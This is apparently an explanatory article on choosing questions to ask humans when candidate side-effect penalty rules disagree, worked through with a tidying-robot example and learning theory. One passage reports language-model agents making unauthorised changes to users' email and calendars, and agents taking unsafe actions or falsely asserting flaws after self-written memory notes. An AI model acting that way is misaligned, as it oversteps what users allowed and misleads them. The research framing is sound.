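# Querying humans where competing side-effect penalty hypotheses disagree

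## Why a few human objections fit several penalties

In AI safety research, a *side effect* is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. The agent may be a household robot or a program that answers someone's email. It can learn from people's objections to particular side effects. But a handful of objections nearly always fits several rules for what to avoid, and the person meant only one of them. Querying on disagreement is a family of methods for finding out which one. Designers look for the few situations where the rules give different results, and the agent asks a person about those.

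### Side effects and learned penalties

The usual example of a side effect is a broken vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward covers only the box, so the robot will probably take the shortest path and knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can subtract reward for a broken vase. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many other disruptions, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall, and it may not be feasible to list them all beforehand. They proposed, among other things, learning the penalty instead of writing it by hand.

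A *side-effect penalty* is a term in the agent's objective that counts against side effects a person would object to. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes how a simulated robot can learn one. A person labels some of the robot's actions as acceptable or unacceptable, a classifier extends the labels to unlabelled situations, and the robot plans again with the penalty included. The penalty is 5 for a mild side effect (breaking a vase on carpet) and 10 for a severe one (breaking it on a hard floor). Suppose each step adds 1 to the total the robot minimises, the path through the vase takes six steps, and the detour takes eight. Without the penalty, the totals are 6 and 8, so the robot walks through the vase. The severe penalty raises the shorter path's total to 16, so the robot takes the detour.

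All of this depends on the classifier extending the labels correctly. The right penalty depends on how much a given user will tolerate in a given environment, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) includes this dependence in its definition. A designer therefore can't look the penalty up, and the labels have to come from the user, who will not supply very many.

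### Four rules that fit the same record

Suppose a robot tidies a house where a guest is staying. In past episodes the householder objected whenever the robot moved an object that was fragile, blue, on a high shelf and owned by the guest. She never objected when it moved an object with none of these features. No object in the record had only some of the four.

A *penalty hypothesis* is one candidate rule for which side effects to penalise, consistent with the human verdicts so far. Four simple ones are available here: penalise moving fragile objects, or blue objects, or objects on high shelves, or the guest's objects. Each reproduces the whole record without a mistake. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing the record is

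P(*h* | record) = P(record | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(record | *h′*) P(*h′*),

where the sum runs over all four hypotheses. Since P(record | *h*) equals 1 for each of them, the formula returns whatever probabilities the robot started with. A thousand more labels of the same kind would change nothing.

Numerical penalties have the same problem. An object has features φ = (fragile, blue, shelf, guest), each 0 or 1, and its penalty is the weighted sum *w*·φ. The record contains only (1,1,1,1) and (0,0,0,0), so it can determine only the sum of the four weights. If moving the guest's vase deserves a penalty of 10, then the weights (10,0,0,0), (0,10,0,0) and (2.5,2.5,2.5,2.5) all fit.

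*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two environments share the same features and true reward, but the second allows feature differences that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Then some wrong reward fits all the feedback the first environment could yield, even if that feedback is unlimited and error-free, but conflicts with feedback from the second. The theorem concerns reward learning in general, but a penalty is part of the reward, so the result carries over to side effects fairly directly.

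An earlier example, from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), does concern side effects. A designer writes a reward for a robot in a world of grass and dirt, but the test world contains lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot should treat the two as equally likely, whichever the designer wrote down. In another test world, two sensors that had always agreed now disagree about some cells, which one reads as grass and the other as the target. A robot that takes the written reward literally heads for those cells, while one that treats both readings as possible and plans cautiously goes to a target on which the sensors agree.

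### Why the agent may settle on the wrong feature

Most learning systems end up with one rule instead of keeping all four open. If the householder cares about fragility, then blueness, height and ownership are *spurious features*, meaning that they accompanied the objectionable effects in the data but are not what the householder objects to.

The evidence on which feature a system picks comes from image classification and goal learning, so applying it to penalties is again an inference. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reports that standard training tends to favour the most salient feature, as does training several networks separately, and proposes diversify-then-disambiguate training as a remedy. It cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place. A classifier can learn to spot the drain and then do badly on the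 patients who most need a diagnosis.

A feature's salience has little to do with what anyone wanted the system to learn. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that image classifiers mostly learned colour when colour and shape predicted the label equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that had learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their later choices, though not always. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross went on to favour crosses, while one that had learned to reach a red diamond went on to favour red things. The tidying robot can probably tell from a camera image that an object is blue more easily than it can tell who owns it, but that is a poor reason to base a rule about what to leave alone on colour.

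### The candidate pool

A *query* is one question to a person about one state, action, feature or pair of outcomes. The *candidate pool* is the set of unlabelled states or events from which one can choose queries. In the running example, the pool holds 1,000 new events in which the robot moves an object. In 960 of them, the four features are all present or all absent, as in the record. The other 40, where the features differ, are *disagreement states*, meaning states or events on which at least two surviving penalty hypotheses imply different verdicts.

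| Event: the robot moves… | Fragile rule | Blue rule | High-shelf rule | Guest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the guest's blue glass vase, on a high shelf | penalise | penalise | penalise | penalise |
| the householder's grey plastic bin, on the floor | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| the householder's clear glass jug, on a high shelf (disagreement state) | penalise | allow | penalise | allow |

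The robot learns nothing from an answer about the vase or the bin. If the householder objects to moving the jug, only the fragile and high-shelf rules remain possible, and if she doesn't mind, only the blue and guest rules do.

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with every answer received so far. In this example it starts with four hypotheses and has two left after the answer about the jug. In practice, version spaces are often too large to list, so researchers draw a small set of hypotheses, a *committee*, and compare its members to find disagreement states. *Expected information gain* is how much an answer will reduce uncertainty, on average, about which hypothesis is true. It is zero for the vase and the bin. The *query budget* is the limit on the number of queries or on total human effort.

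The proportion of 40 to 960 also explains why a wrong rule can go unnoticed. Any two of the four rules agree on at least 96% of the pool, so a robot with the wrong one will look well behaved in most spot checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about goals. In its example, a mouse searches a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually lead to the same moves. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy within ε of the best. If the situations that separate the two goals make up no more than a fraction ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass as good enough. With 4% of events separating the rules, a tolerance of 0.04 would be enough for a wrong rule to pass.

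### Two costly errors

Suppose the householder cares about fragility but the robot has learned the blue rule. It will move her glass jug, *permitting a harmful effect*, and refuse to move a blue plastic bucket, *penalising a harmless effect*.

Work on side effects has long had to prevent harmful changes without blocking necessary ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives an example of each: a robot should walk around a vase but must break eggs to make an omelette. The simulations in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) produced both errors. Agents with a general penalty on changing the environment treated putting a battery into a toy train as a side effect, and let the train run out of power. An agent that inferred the person's preferences from the state of the room avoided that mistake but broke a vase. The vase stood far from any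 route the person would sensibly take, so the agent gave it a weight near zero.

Current language-model agents make the permissive error fairly often. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agents made unauthorised changes, harmful or not, in 15.2% of 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, although every model was instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous.

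Both errors can also come from a single remark. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write notes to themselves after harmless sessions. When users had told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores, it later took unsafe actions in 66 to 81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, compared with under 1% without the notes. When users had complained about feedback that let errors through, Claude Opus 4.7 later asserted flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. These agents were not learning side-effect penalties, but the ambiguity is much the same, since "No need to check with me" fits a rule about this chore, all chores or everything.

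If one of the four rules is true, a robot that penalises whatever any of them penalises will never permit a harmful effect. But each of the 40 mixed events has at least one of the features, so the robot would refuse all 40, including every one the householder would have been happy with. Asking her is a way to avoid refusing those events.

### What any saving depends on

Asking people about states where the hypotheses disagree saves effort only if the true hypothesis is among the candidates, someone can find or build such states, and people answer correctly.

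The four rules above are a tiny fraction of those that fit the record. Four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations, and the record settles the verdict on only two, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different rules fit it. Suppose the robot considers only the four, but the householder objects only to moving things that are both fragile and the guest's. She does not mind the robot moving her own glass jug, so it drops the fragile and high-shelf rules. She does not mind it moving the guest's brown suitcase on the floor either, so it drops the guest rule. Only the blue rule is left, and the robot is now certain of a false rule even though both answers were truthful. A similar failure follows if the robot's description of the world leaves out the feature that matters, which is why Saisubramanian and colleagues require a state representation rich enough to learn the side effect from.

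Disagreement states may also be missing or rare. If all 1,000 events had been like the 960, no question about them would have helped. In a gridworld with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly sampled pairs of trajectories rarely differed in lava contact, so many comparisons between them were uninformative. Sometimes one can build the missing case. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a robot that should keep away from a laptop with a cup beside it. When trained on corrections to the arm's path, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them marked the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop instead of changing the robot's motion, one model learned a cost function close to the true one. The researchers generated these corrections themselves, so the result is weak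 evidence of what ordinary users would do. The study also concerns robot preferences in general, not side-effect penalties specifically.

The condition researchers most often assume is that people answer correctly. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that human feedback is immediate and accurate when it arrives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in the situations that separate two goals, but concede that in practice the reward may be wrong there. People may well have the same difficulty, because a disagreement state is by construction an unfamiliar mix of features, and the householder may never have thought about her own jug on the guest's shelf. If she cares about fragility but absent-mindedly approves the jug, a robot that treats her answer as certain will eliminate the fragile rule, and no later answer will restore it.

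## Theory with reliable answers: how many questions separate the hypotheses

If the list of penalty hypotheses is finite, the true one is on it, and the householder never gives a wrong answer, then finding how many questions she has to answer is a counting problem. Learning theorists have solved much of it for classifiers, which are rules that sort inputs into groups. A penalty hypothesis that labels every event "penalise" or "allow" is a classifier, so their theorems apply to it wherever the assumptions hold, though their simulation results are less certain to carry over.

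### The floor of log₂(*n*) questions

A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so *m* questions can produce at most 2ᵐ sequences of answers. If two hypotheses predict the same sequence, we can't tell from the answers which is true. Separating *n* hypotheses therefore takes *n* different sequences, which means 2ᵐ ≥ *n*, or *m* ≥ log₂(*n*). This lower bound on the worst case holds however the questions are chosen, even if each one depends on earlier answers. If the hypotheses start equally likely, the average number of questions can't fall below log₂(*n*) either, since each answer carries at most one bit and identifying one of *n* equally likely hypotheses takes log₂(*n*) bits.

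Separating the tidying robot's four rules takes at least two questions, and two are enough. Asking whether the robot may move the householder's jug separates the fragile and high-shelf rules from the blue and guest rules, as before. Asking the same about her blue glass bowl, which is on the floor, separates the fragile and blue rules from the high-shelf and guest rules. If she objects in both cases, she cares about fragile things. If she objects only to moving the jug, she cares about things on high shelves, and if only to moving the bowl, about blue things. If she objects to neither, she must care about the guest's property.

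Allowing more than two possible answers lowers the minimum number of questions. If the householder can reply "fine", "a bit annoying" or "never do that", and each hypothesis predicts which reply they will give, the base of the logarithm rises from 2 to 3, and 64 hypotheses need at least four questions instead of six.

### Pools that isolate one hypothesis at a time

The pool may not contain anything as convenient as the jug and the bowl. Suppose every mixed event involved an object with exactly one of the four features: a clear glass tumbler, a blue bucket, a grey box on a high shelf or the guest's brown suitcase. The robot asks about the tumbler first, and if she objects, it has its answer after one question. Otherwise it asks about the bucket and then, if necessary, the box. It never has to ask about the suitcase, because once the other three rules are ruled out, only the guest rule is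 left. If the four rules are equally likely, the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 questions, and the worst case is 3.

That is only slightly worse than 2, but the gap grows quickly. For *n* hypotheses, the average is (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/(2*n*) and the worst case is *n* − 1.

| Hypotheses | Every question splits evenly | Every question isolates one: average | Every question isolates one: worst case |
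|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 8.4 | 15 |
| 64 | 6 | 32.5 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 512.5 | 1,023 |

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) describes a case in which each of *n* hypotheses corresponds to a separate interval on a line, and each question asks whether a single point lies in the true interval. Every method then needs a number of questions proportional to *n*. If the learner can instead ask whether the true interval lies within a larger region, log₂(*n*) questions (rounded up) are enough. For the robot, the equivalent of a larger region is an object with half of the suspect features. If the house contains no such object, someone has to build or describe one.

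Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, found the same problem with a simple classifier, a straight line that divides points in a plane. If the points lie on a circle, a line can cut off any single point, or none. To tell "none" from "just one", a learner must see every label. Dasgupta also constructed a class of hypotheses for which even the average number of labels needed is at least an eighth of the pool. Well-chosen questions therefore don't always save an exponential amount, and the saving depends on the hypotheses and the pool.

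The robot can reach the floor and still save no questions. The 16,384 rules that fit its record have a floor of 14 questions. The robot can reach that floor by asking about one object from each of the 14 open combinations of features, since every answer halves the set of rules. But by then the householder has judged every kind of object. Two questions were enough earlier only because the robot had already narrowed the 16,384 rules to four, and none of the householder's answers justified that narrowing.

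### What random labelling costs

A robot with no policy for choosing questions would ask about whatever it was doing, which amounts to labelling events at random. With 40 disagreement states among 1,000 events, it would take 1/0.04 = 25 questions on average to reach the first one. The chance of missing them all in *k* questions is 0.96ᵏ, which first drops below 5% at *k* = 74, so the householder would have to answer 74 questions to give the robot a 95% chance of learning anything about which hypothesis is right.

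One disagreement state isn't enough to separate the hypotheses either. Suppose 20 of the 40 disagreement states are like the jug and the other 20 are like the bowl. Once the robot has a label for one kind, only the other kind helps, and that kind makes up 2% of the pool. Finding one takes another 50 random draws on average, so random labelling takes about 75 questions in total, when two well-chosen questions would be enough.

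The robot can get this saving without choosing its questions cleverly. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that is the model for a family of methods called disagreement-based learning. The learner looks at unlabelled cases one at a time and asks for a label only if the remaining hypotheses disagree about it. The robot would still look through 75 events on average, but it would ask the householder about only two of them. Looking takes little effort if the events are simulated steps or stored camera images, and more if the robot has to find them.

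Most of this saving comes from disagreement states being rare. If they made up half of the pool, again split evenly between the two kinds, random labelling would need six questions instead of 75.

### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed choosing questions with a committee instead of the whole version space. With a committee of two, the robot would proceed as follows:

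1. Draw an unlabelled event at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
3. If both give the same verdict on the event, discard it and return to step 1.
4. If they differ, ask the householder, remove every hypothesis that conflicts with her answer, and return to step 1.

Seung and colleagues also allowed larger committees, asking about inputs that divide the members equally. As the committee grows, each question comes closer to halving the version space.

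Even a committee of two tends to pick good questions. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) point out in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that if hypotheses with a combined probability of *x* would penalise an event, two hypotheses drawn at random disagree about it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). With 64 equally likely hypotheses, that probability is 1/2 for an event that splits them evenly and about 0.03 for one that isolates a single hypothesis, so the committee is about 16 times as likely to ask about the even split. With four hypotheses, the probabilities are 1/2 and 3/8, so the committee only slightly favours the even split.

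Seung and colleagues analysed the method on two toy problems. In one, the high-low game, the learner looks for a threshold between 0 and 1, and each answer reveals whether a proposed number is above or below it. In a household version, a robot would learn how far, up to a metre, it may push an armchair before the owner minds. Each question about the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so ten questions narrow it to about a millimetre. Ten questions at random distances leave a range of about 17 centimetres on average, and reaching a millimetre takes about 2,000 random questions. In general, the error falls as 2⁻ᵐ with *m* midpoint questions and as 1/*m* with *m* random ones. A committee of two doesn't find the exact midpoint, but it gains about 0.84 bits per question out of a possible 1.

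The other toy problem was the perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted features and checks whether the total is above zero. This is close to a penalty of the form *w*·φ, with an objection whenever the sum is high enough. The error again fell exponentially with the number of questions when a committee chose them, but only in rough inverse proportion to that number when they were chosen at random. However, until the number of questions passed roughly the number of weights, the committee of two did about as well as random selection. If penalties behaved the same way, one with 50 weights would need something like 50 answers before the choice of questions made a difference, which is more than most householders would tolerate.

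The comparison somewhat understates the benefit for the tidying robot, though. The perceptrons received random vectors as inputs, and two perceptrons that have learned little disagree about a large share of those. In the robot's pool, disagreement is rare from the start, so skipping the cases where the hypotheses agree helps from the first question. For the perceptrons, disagreement becomes rare only later. The time it takes to find the next question then grows as the inverse of the error, because a committee that has nearly converged rejects almost every input.

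### When the error falls exponentially

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) turned these calculations into a theorem in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. The theorem requires every question the committee picks to have an expected information gain above some fixed *g* > 0, whatever the earlier answers were. It also requires a finite VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Under these conditions, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions.

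The proof compares the information from labelling every event in the stream with the information from the committee's questions. If someone labelled every event, the total information would grow only logarithmically with the number of events, because most new labels soon become predictable. Each question adds at least *g* on average, so the information from questions grows at least linearly with the number of questions. The questions are a subset of the events and can't carry more information than all the events together, so the gaps between questions must lengthen exponentially. A long gap means that two hypotheses drawn from the version space rarely disagree. The theory treats the true rule as another draw from the same distribution, so the robot's own rule is also rarely wrong.

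The lower bound on information gain is the hard condition to meet. Freund and colleagues prove a bound of 0.672 bits, in any number of dimensions, for a geometric problem in which the version space is always a convex body and the prior and inputs are uniform. They extend the result to perceptrons when the prior and inputs are close to uniform, but the bound can be much smaller, and the proof needs a starting phase in which the learner gets a label for every random input it receives. Household objects are far from uniformly distributed, and the robot's difficulty is that four features nearly always appeared together.

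A pool of isolating events makes the bound nearly useless. With 64 equally likely hypotheses, asking about one such event yields an expected 0.12 bits of information, and this gain shrinks towards zero as the number of hypotheses grows. The theorem's limit on the number of questions is proportional to 1/*g*, so it grows as the gain shrinks.

High information gain alone isn't sufficient, either. Suppose the robot must learn one threshold for the armchair and another for a lamp. It could keep asking about the midpoint of the armchair's range, gain a full bit every time, and never learn about the lamp. The committee avoids this because it picks from events the robot encounters, and some of those involve the lamp.

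The theorem is no help in planning a small query budget. With *d* = 4, *g* = 0.672, a tolerated error of 1% and 95% reliability, its limit is about 1,600 questions. Dasgupta's rough figure for learning from random labels, *d* divided by the tolerated error, gives 400. The constants in the proof are loose, and the theorem describes how the count grows as the tolerated error shrinks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the committee does worse than random selection.

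Like the tolerance ε in training, the tolerated error is a share of events, so a wrong rule can pass if the events that would expose it are rare enough. The algorithm stops after a long enough run of events without disagreement. For a 1% error with 95% reliability, it requires a run of about 640 events after two questions. To protect against a rare but harmful side effect, the designer would have to set the tolerance well below that effect's frequency.

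### Greedy splitting

A robot that can score every event in the pool can choose its questions, rather than wait for a random event on which the hypotheses disagree. It can ask about the event that divides the surviving hypotheses most evenly, remove the hypotheses that the answer contradicts, and repeat. Nowak calls this generalised binary search. The method is greedy because the robot plans only one question ahead. Finding the best full sequence of questions is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in general.

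Greedy splitting, which looks only one question ahead, can take many more questions than necessary. Dasgupta gives a family of cases with very unequal prior probabilities in which the best plan takes fewer than three questions on average. With 201 hypotheses, greedy splitting takes at least 50. An uneven question may lead to a group of hypotheses that later questions separate quickly, but the greedy rule evaluates only the next question.

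But he also proves that things can't get much worse. If the hypotheses are equally likely, greedy splitting needs on average at most 4 ln(*n*) times as many questions as the best plan. For 64 hypotheses the factor is about 17. If the best plan takes six questions, greedy splitting is therefore certain to finish within 100 on average, which is no comfort, since it can never need more than 63. The guarantee only begins to mean something for long lists. (Lee and colleagues derive a separate label bound for choosing among a few trained networks.)

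Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove a weaker bound with a more flexible argument. Adaptive submodularity is a form of diminishing returns, in which the expected benefit of a question never grows as more answers come in. Here the benefit is the share of the original probability that an answer is expected to eliminate. At the start, asking about the jug eliminates half. If the householder has already answered about the bowl, only half is left, and asking about the jug eliminates half of that, or a quarter of the original. When a problem has this property, the greedy method stays within a known factor of the best plan. In this case the factor is (ln(*n*) + 1)², or about 27 for 64 hypotheses, compared with Dasgupta's 17.

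In return, the proof extends to cases where some questions burden the householder more than others, to questions with more than two answers and, with further work, to answers that may be wrong. The property also saves computing time. An event's score can only fall, so the robot needn't rescore any event whose old score is already below the best current score.

Nowak identified two conditions under which greedy splitting comes within a constant factor of the log₂(*n*) floor. First, there must be a mix of events of which every hypothesis penalises a sizeable share and allows a sizeable share. Second, any two events must be connected by a chain of events in which each step changes the verdicts of only a few hypotheses.

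The running example shows why this helps. All four rules penalise moving the guest's vase, and none penalises moving the plastic bin. A series of objects can lead from the vase to the bin by losing one feature at a time. Each step flips one rule's verdict, so halfway along two rules penalise moving the object and two allow it. With 64 features and 64 rules, Nowak's bound guarantees an answer within 11 questions, and on such a series six are enough. A pool of isolating events offers no such path, because the step from the vase to an object with a single feature flips 63 verdicts at once. A designer who can add to the pool should therefore add intermediate cases in which the suspect features drop out one by one.

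A pool that fails these conditions may still be good. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives examples in which Nowak's bound is far higher than the number of questions needed.

Nowak also offers some protection when the true rule is missing from the list, which is how the robot earlier became certain of the blue rule. The learner divides its budget into three parts. It uses one for greedy splitting and another for labels for randomly chosen events, and picks a winner from each. It uses the third to ask about events where the two winners disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes there. With a budget of *B* questions, the expected error exceeds that of the better winner by at most √(3/*B*). This guarantee is weak for small budgets, since the margin is 32 percentage points with 30 questions and 10 with 300. The method also can only return a rule from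 the list.

### Label counts for reasoning shortcuts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, count labels for a problem much like the robot's, but without side effects. A neurosymbolic system uses a neural network to recognise concepts, such as handwritten digits, and logical rules to reason about them. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of concepts that still satisfies all the rules. In their example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last outputs to add to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, and seven of them are wrong. A label reveals the true digit for one output.

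They prove that with *k* wrong assignments and *r* possible digits, every method needs at least log*ᵣ*(*k* + 1) labels in the worst case, rounded up, and that labelling every disputed output is always enough. In the example, these limits are two and four, and two labels are enough. If the first output is 0, the last must be 3, which leaves two assignments, and one label from the middle pair decides between them. They also prove that a method that always labels the output with the most candidate values needs at most *k* labels, or the number of disputed outputs if that is smaller. The proof assumes that the learner can list every assignment that satisfies the rules.

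They give no such proof for random or greedy selection, only observations. They report that random selection needs about (*N*/*D*) × *k* log₂(*k*) labels in expectation, where *N* is the number of outputs and *D* the number in dispute. Greedy selection, which picks the label that would eliminate the most wrong assignments, typically needs *k* log₂(*k*) labels or fewer, but they state that it has no formal worst-case guarantee.

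The factor *N*/*D* makes sense because rarer disagreements take more draws to find, which is also why the robot's pool required 25 draws. The rest of the formula is hard to take literally, since with seven wrong assignments it gives about 20 labels for a system that has only four outputs to label. By direct counting, a learner that labels outputs at random without repeats needs 2.33 labels on average, because it wastes a label only when it labels an output and then its partner. Choosing the labels well therefore saves a third of a label on average in this example.

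The experiments in the same paper count constraints copied from the known correct assignment, not questions put to a person, so they don't fill the gap. Across eight benchmark tasks, Takemura and colleagues found no significant overall difference between greedy and random repair. On a driving task with 21 outputs, greedy repair succeeded where random repair failed, but it had to fix all 21.

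## Theory with unreliable answers: choosing questions by expected information gain

Suppose the householder says the opposite of what she means one time in ten, because she is distracted or misreads the picture on the screen. Her answer about the jug then no longer eliminates any of the four rules, but only makes two more likely and the other two less likely. The robot can't choose questions by counting the rules an answer would eliminate, so it needs a measure of how far an answer is likely to shift the probabilities.

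### Entropy and the two forms of the gain

The usual measure is built on *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty in a set of probabilities:

H(*h*) = −Σ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*).

Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits, and a robot that is certain of one rule has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question *x* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer *y*:

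EIG(*x*) = H(*h*) − E[H(*h* | *y*, *x*)].

Only the fragile rule protects the clear glass tumbler on the floor, so the householder objects with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. If she objects, the fragile rule's probability rises to 75% and the entropy falls to 1.208 bits. If she doesn't, the rule's probability drops to about 4% and the entropy is 1.751 bits. The expected entropy is therefore 1.588 bits, and the question's expected information gain is 0.412 bits.

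This takes a fresh set of probabilities for every possible answer to every possible question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged the formula to avoid that:

EIG(*x*) = H(*y* | *x*) − E[H(*y* | *x*, *h*)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true rule. The two formulas give the same number because the answer and the rule carry equal information about each other.

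A yes-or-no answer with probability *p* has an entropy of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Even if the robot knew the rule, it couldn't predict the householder's slips, and a 10% chance of a slip has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is subtracted from the answer's entropy to get the gain. The jug splits the rules 2–2, so an objection has probability 0.5, the answer's entropy is 1 bit and the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The tumbler splits them 1–3, so the answer's entropy is 0.881 bits and the gain is 0.412 bits, as before.

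A yes-or-no question can yield at most 0.531 bits at this error rate. The minimum number of questions therefore rises from log₂(*n*) to roughly log₂(*n*)/0.531 if the robot must be nearly certain. For 64 hypotheses, that is about 11 questions instead of 6.

### Opposed hypotheses and hard questions

Houlsby and colleagues called their method Bayesian active learning by disagreement because the gain is high when each hypothesis predicts an answer confidently but the hypotheses disagree. An answer can also be unpredictable because the question is hard, as when the robot shows the householder a photograph too dark for her to make out the object and she guesses.

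| Question | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty left if the rule were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder's glass jug on a high shelf (2–2 split) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Clear glass tumbler on the floor (1–3 split) | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| Guest's blue glass vase on a high shelf (all agree) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Photograph too dark to make out | 1 | 1 | 0 |

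A robot that always asked the question with the least predictable answer would rate the photograph as highly as the jug, and above the tumbler. Houlsby and colleagues identify this fault in maximum entropy sampling, an earlier method that leaves out the second term. They add that query by committee can fail in the same way, because it counts the members' votes without accounting for each member's confidence.

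They compared their method with eight others on artificial and real datasets, none of which involved side effects. On average, every other method needed more labels to reach 97.5% of the accuracy achievable by labelling the whole pool. Query by committee was often only slightly worse, but it did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. The information-gain method sometimes did poorly on its first few labels, possibly because the researchers had fixed some of the model's settings in advance. A poor start would matter more to a householder willing to answer only a few questions.

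### What one answer changes

Suppose the robot asks about the jug and the householder objects. An objection had probability 0.9 under the fragile and high-shelf rules, and 0.1 under the blue and guest rules. Multiplying by each rule's starting probability of 0.25 gives 0.225 for the fragile and high-shelf rules and 0.025 for the other two. Dividing by the total of all four, 0.5, gives updated probabilities of 45% each for the fragile and high-shelf rules and 5% each for the blue and guest rules.

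Asking about the jug again would now yield only 0.211 bits, while asking about the blue glass bowl would still yield 0.531, so the robot asks about the bowl next. If the householder objects again, the fragile rule has a probability of 81%, the blue and high-shelf rules 9% each, and the guest rule 1%.

If the robot does ask about the jug a second time and she objects again, the fragile and high-shelf rules together reach 98.8%:

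0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988.

A third question about the jug would then yield just 0.030 bits.

Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The robot asks about the jug until one answer leads the other by two, then does the same with the bowl. It needs about 4.9 questions on average, compared with two when answers are reliable, and ends up with the right rule 97.6% of the time.

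These figures also assume that errors in different answers are independent. If the householder approved of moving the jug because she thought it was plastic, she will probably make the same mistake if she sees the same picture again.

### Volume removal and identical options

Many robots learn from comparisons instead of verdicts. The person watches two behaviours, or trajectories, and picks the better one. Researchers had often chosen these pairs by *volume removal*, which picks the question expected to remove the most total weight from the hypotheses. After an answer, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the answer's probability under that hypothesis, without rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

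With error-free answers, this amounts to eliminating as much probability as possible, as greedy splitting does. With errors it can go badly wrong. For two options, A and B, the expected amount removed is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²,

which depends only on how likely each answer is overall. It is largest, at one half, when the two answers are equally likely. If both options are the same trajectory, every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Every weight is halved, so half of the total weight goes, but rescaling restores exactly the probabilities the robot started with.

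Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. The same formula scores the dark photograph at 0.5, equal to the jug and above the tumbler's 0.42. The researchers argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the optimisation is hard, so the software usually returns a different, more useful question.

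The method can still choose pairs that are almost identical. In one example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the difference.

Expected information gain avoids this if the robot has a model of how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues assume that a person picks A with probability

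P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the reward that the person attaches to each trajectory. Suppose half the hypotheses favour A by a margin of 0.1 and the other half favour B by the same margin. Each then predicts its favourite with a probability of only 52.5%, and the question yields about 0.002 bits. With a margin of 3, the probability is 95% and the question yields about 0.72 bits. Volume removal gives both pairs the same score.

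### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two criteria in four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical control problem, driving on a highway, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching with a robot arm among obstacles. For each task, they generated 500,000 random candidate pairs of trajectories and simulated 100 users, each with randomly chosen reward weights. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

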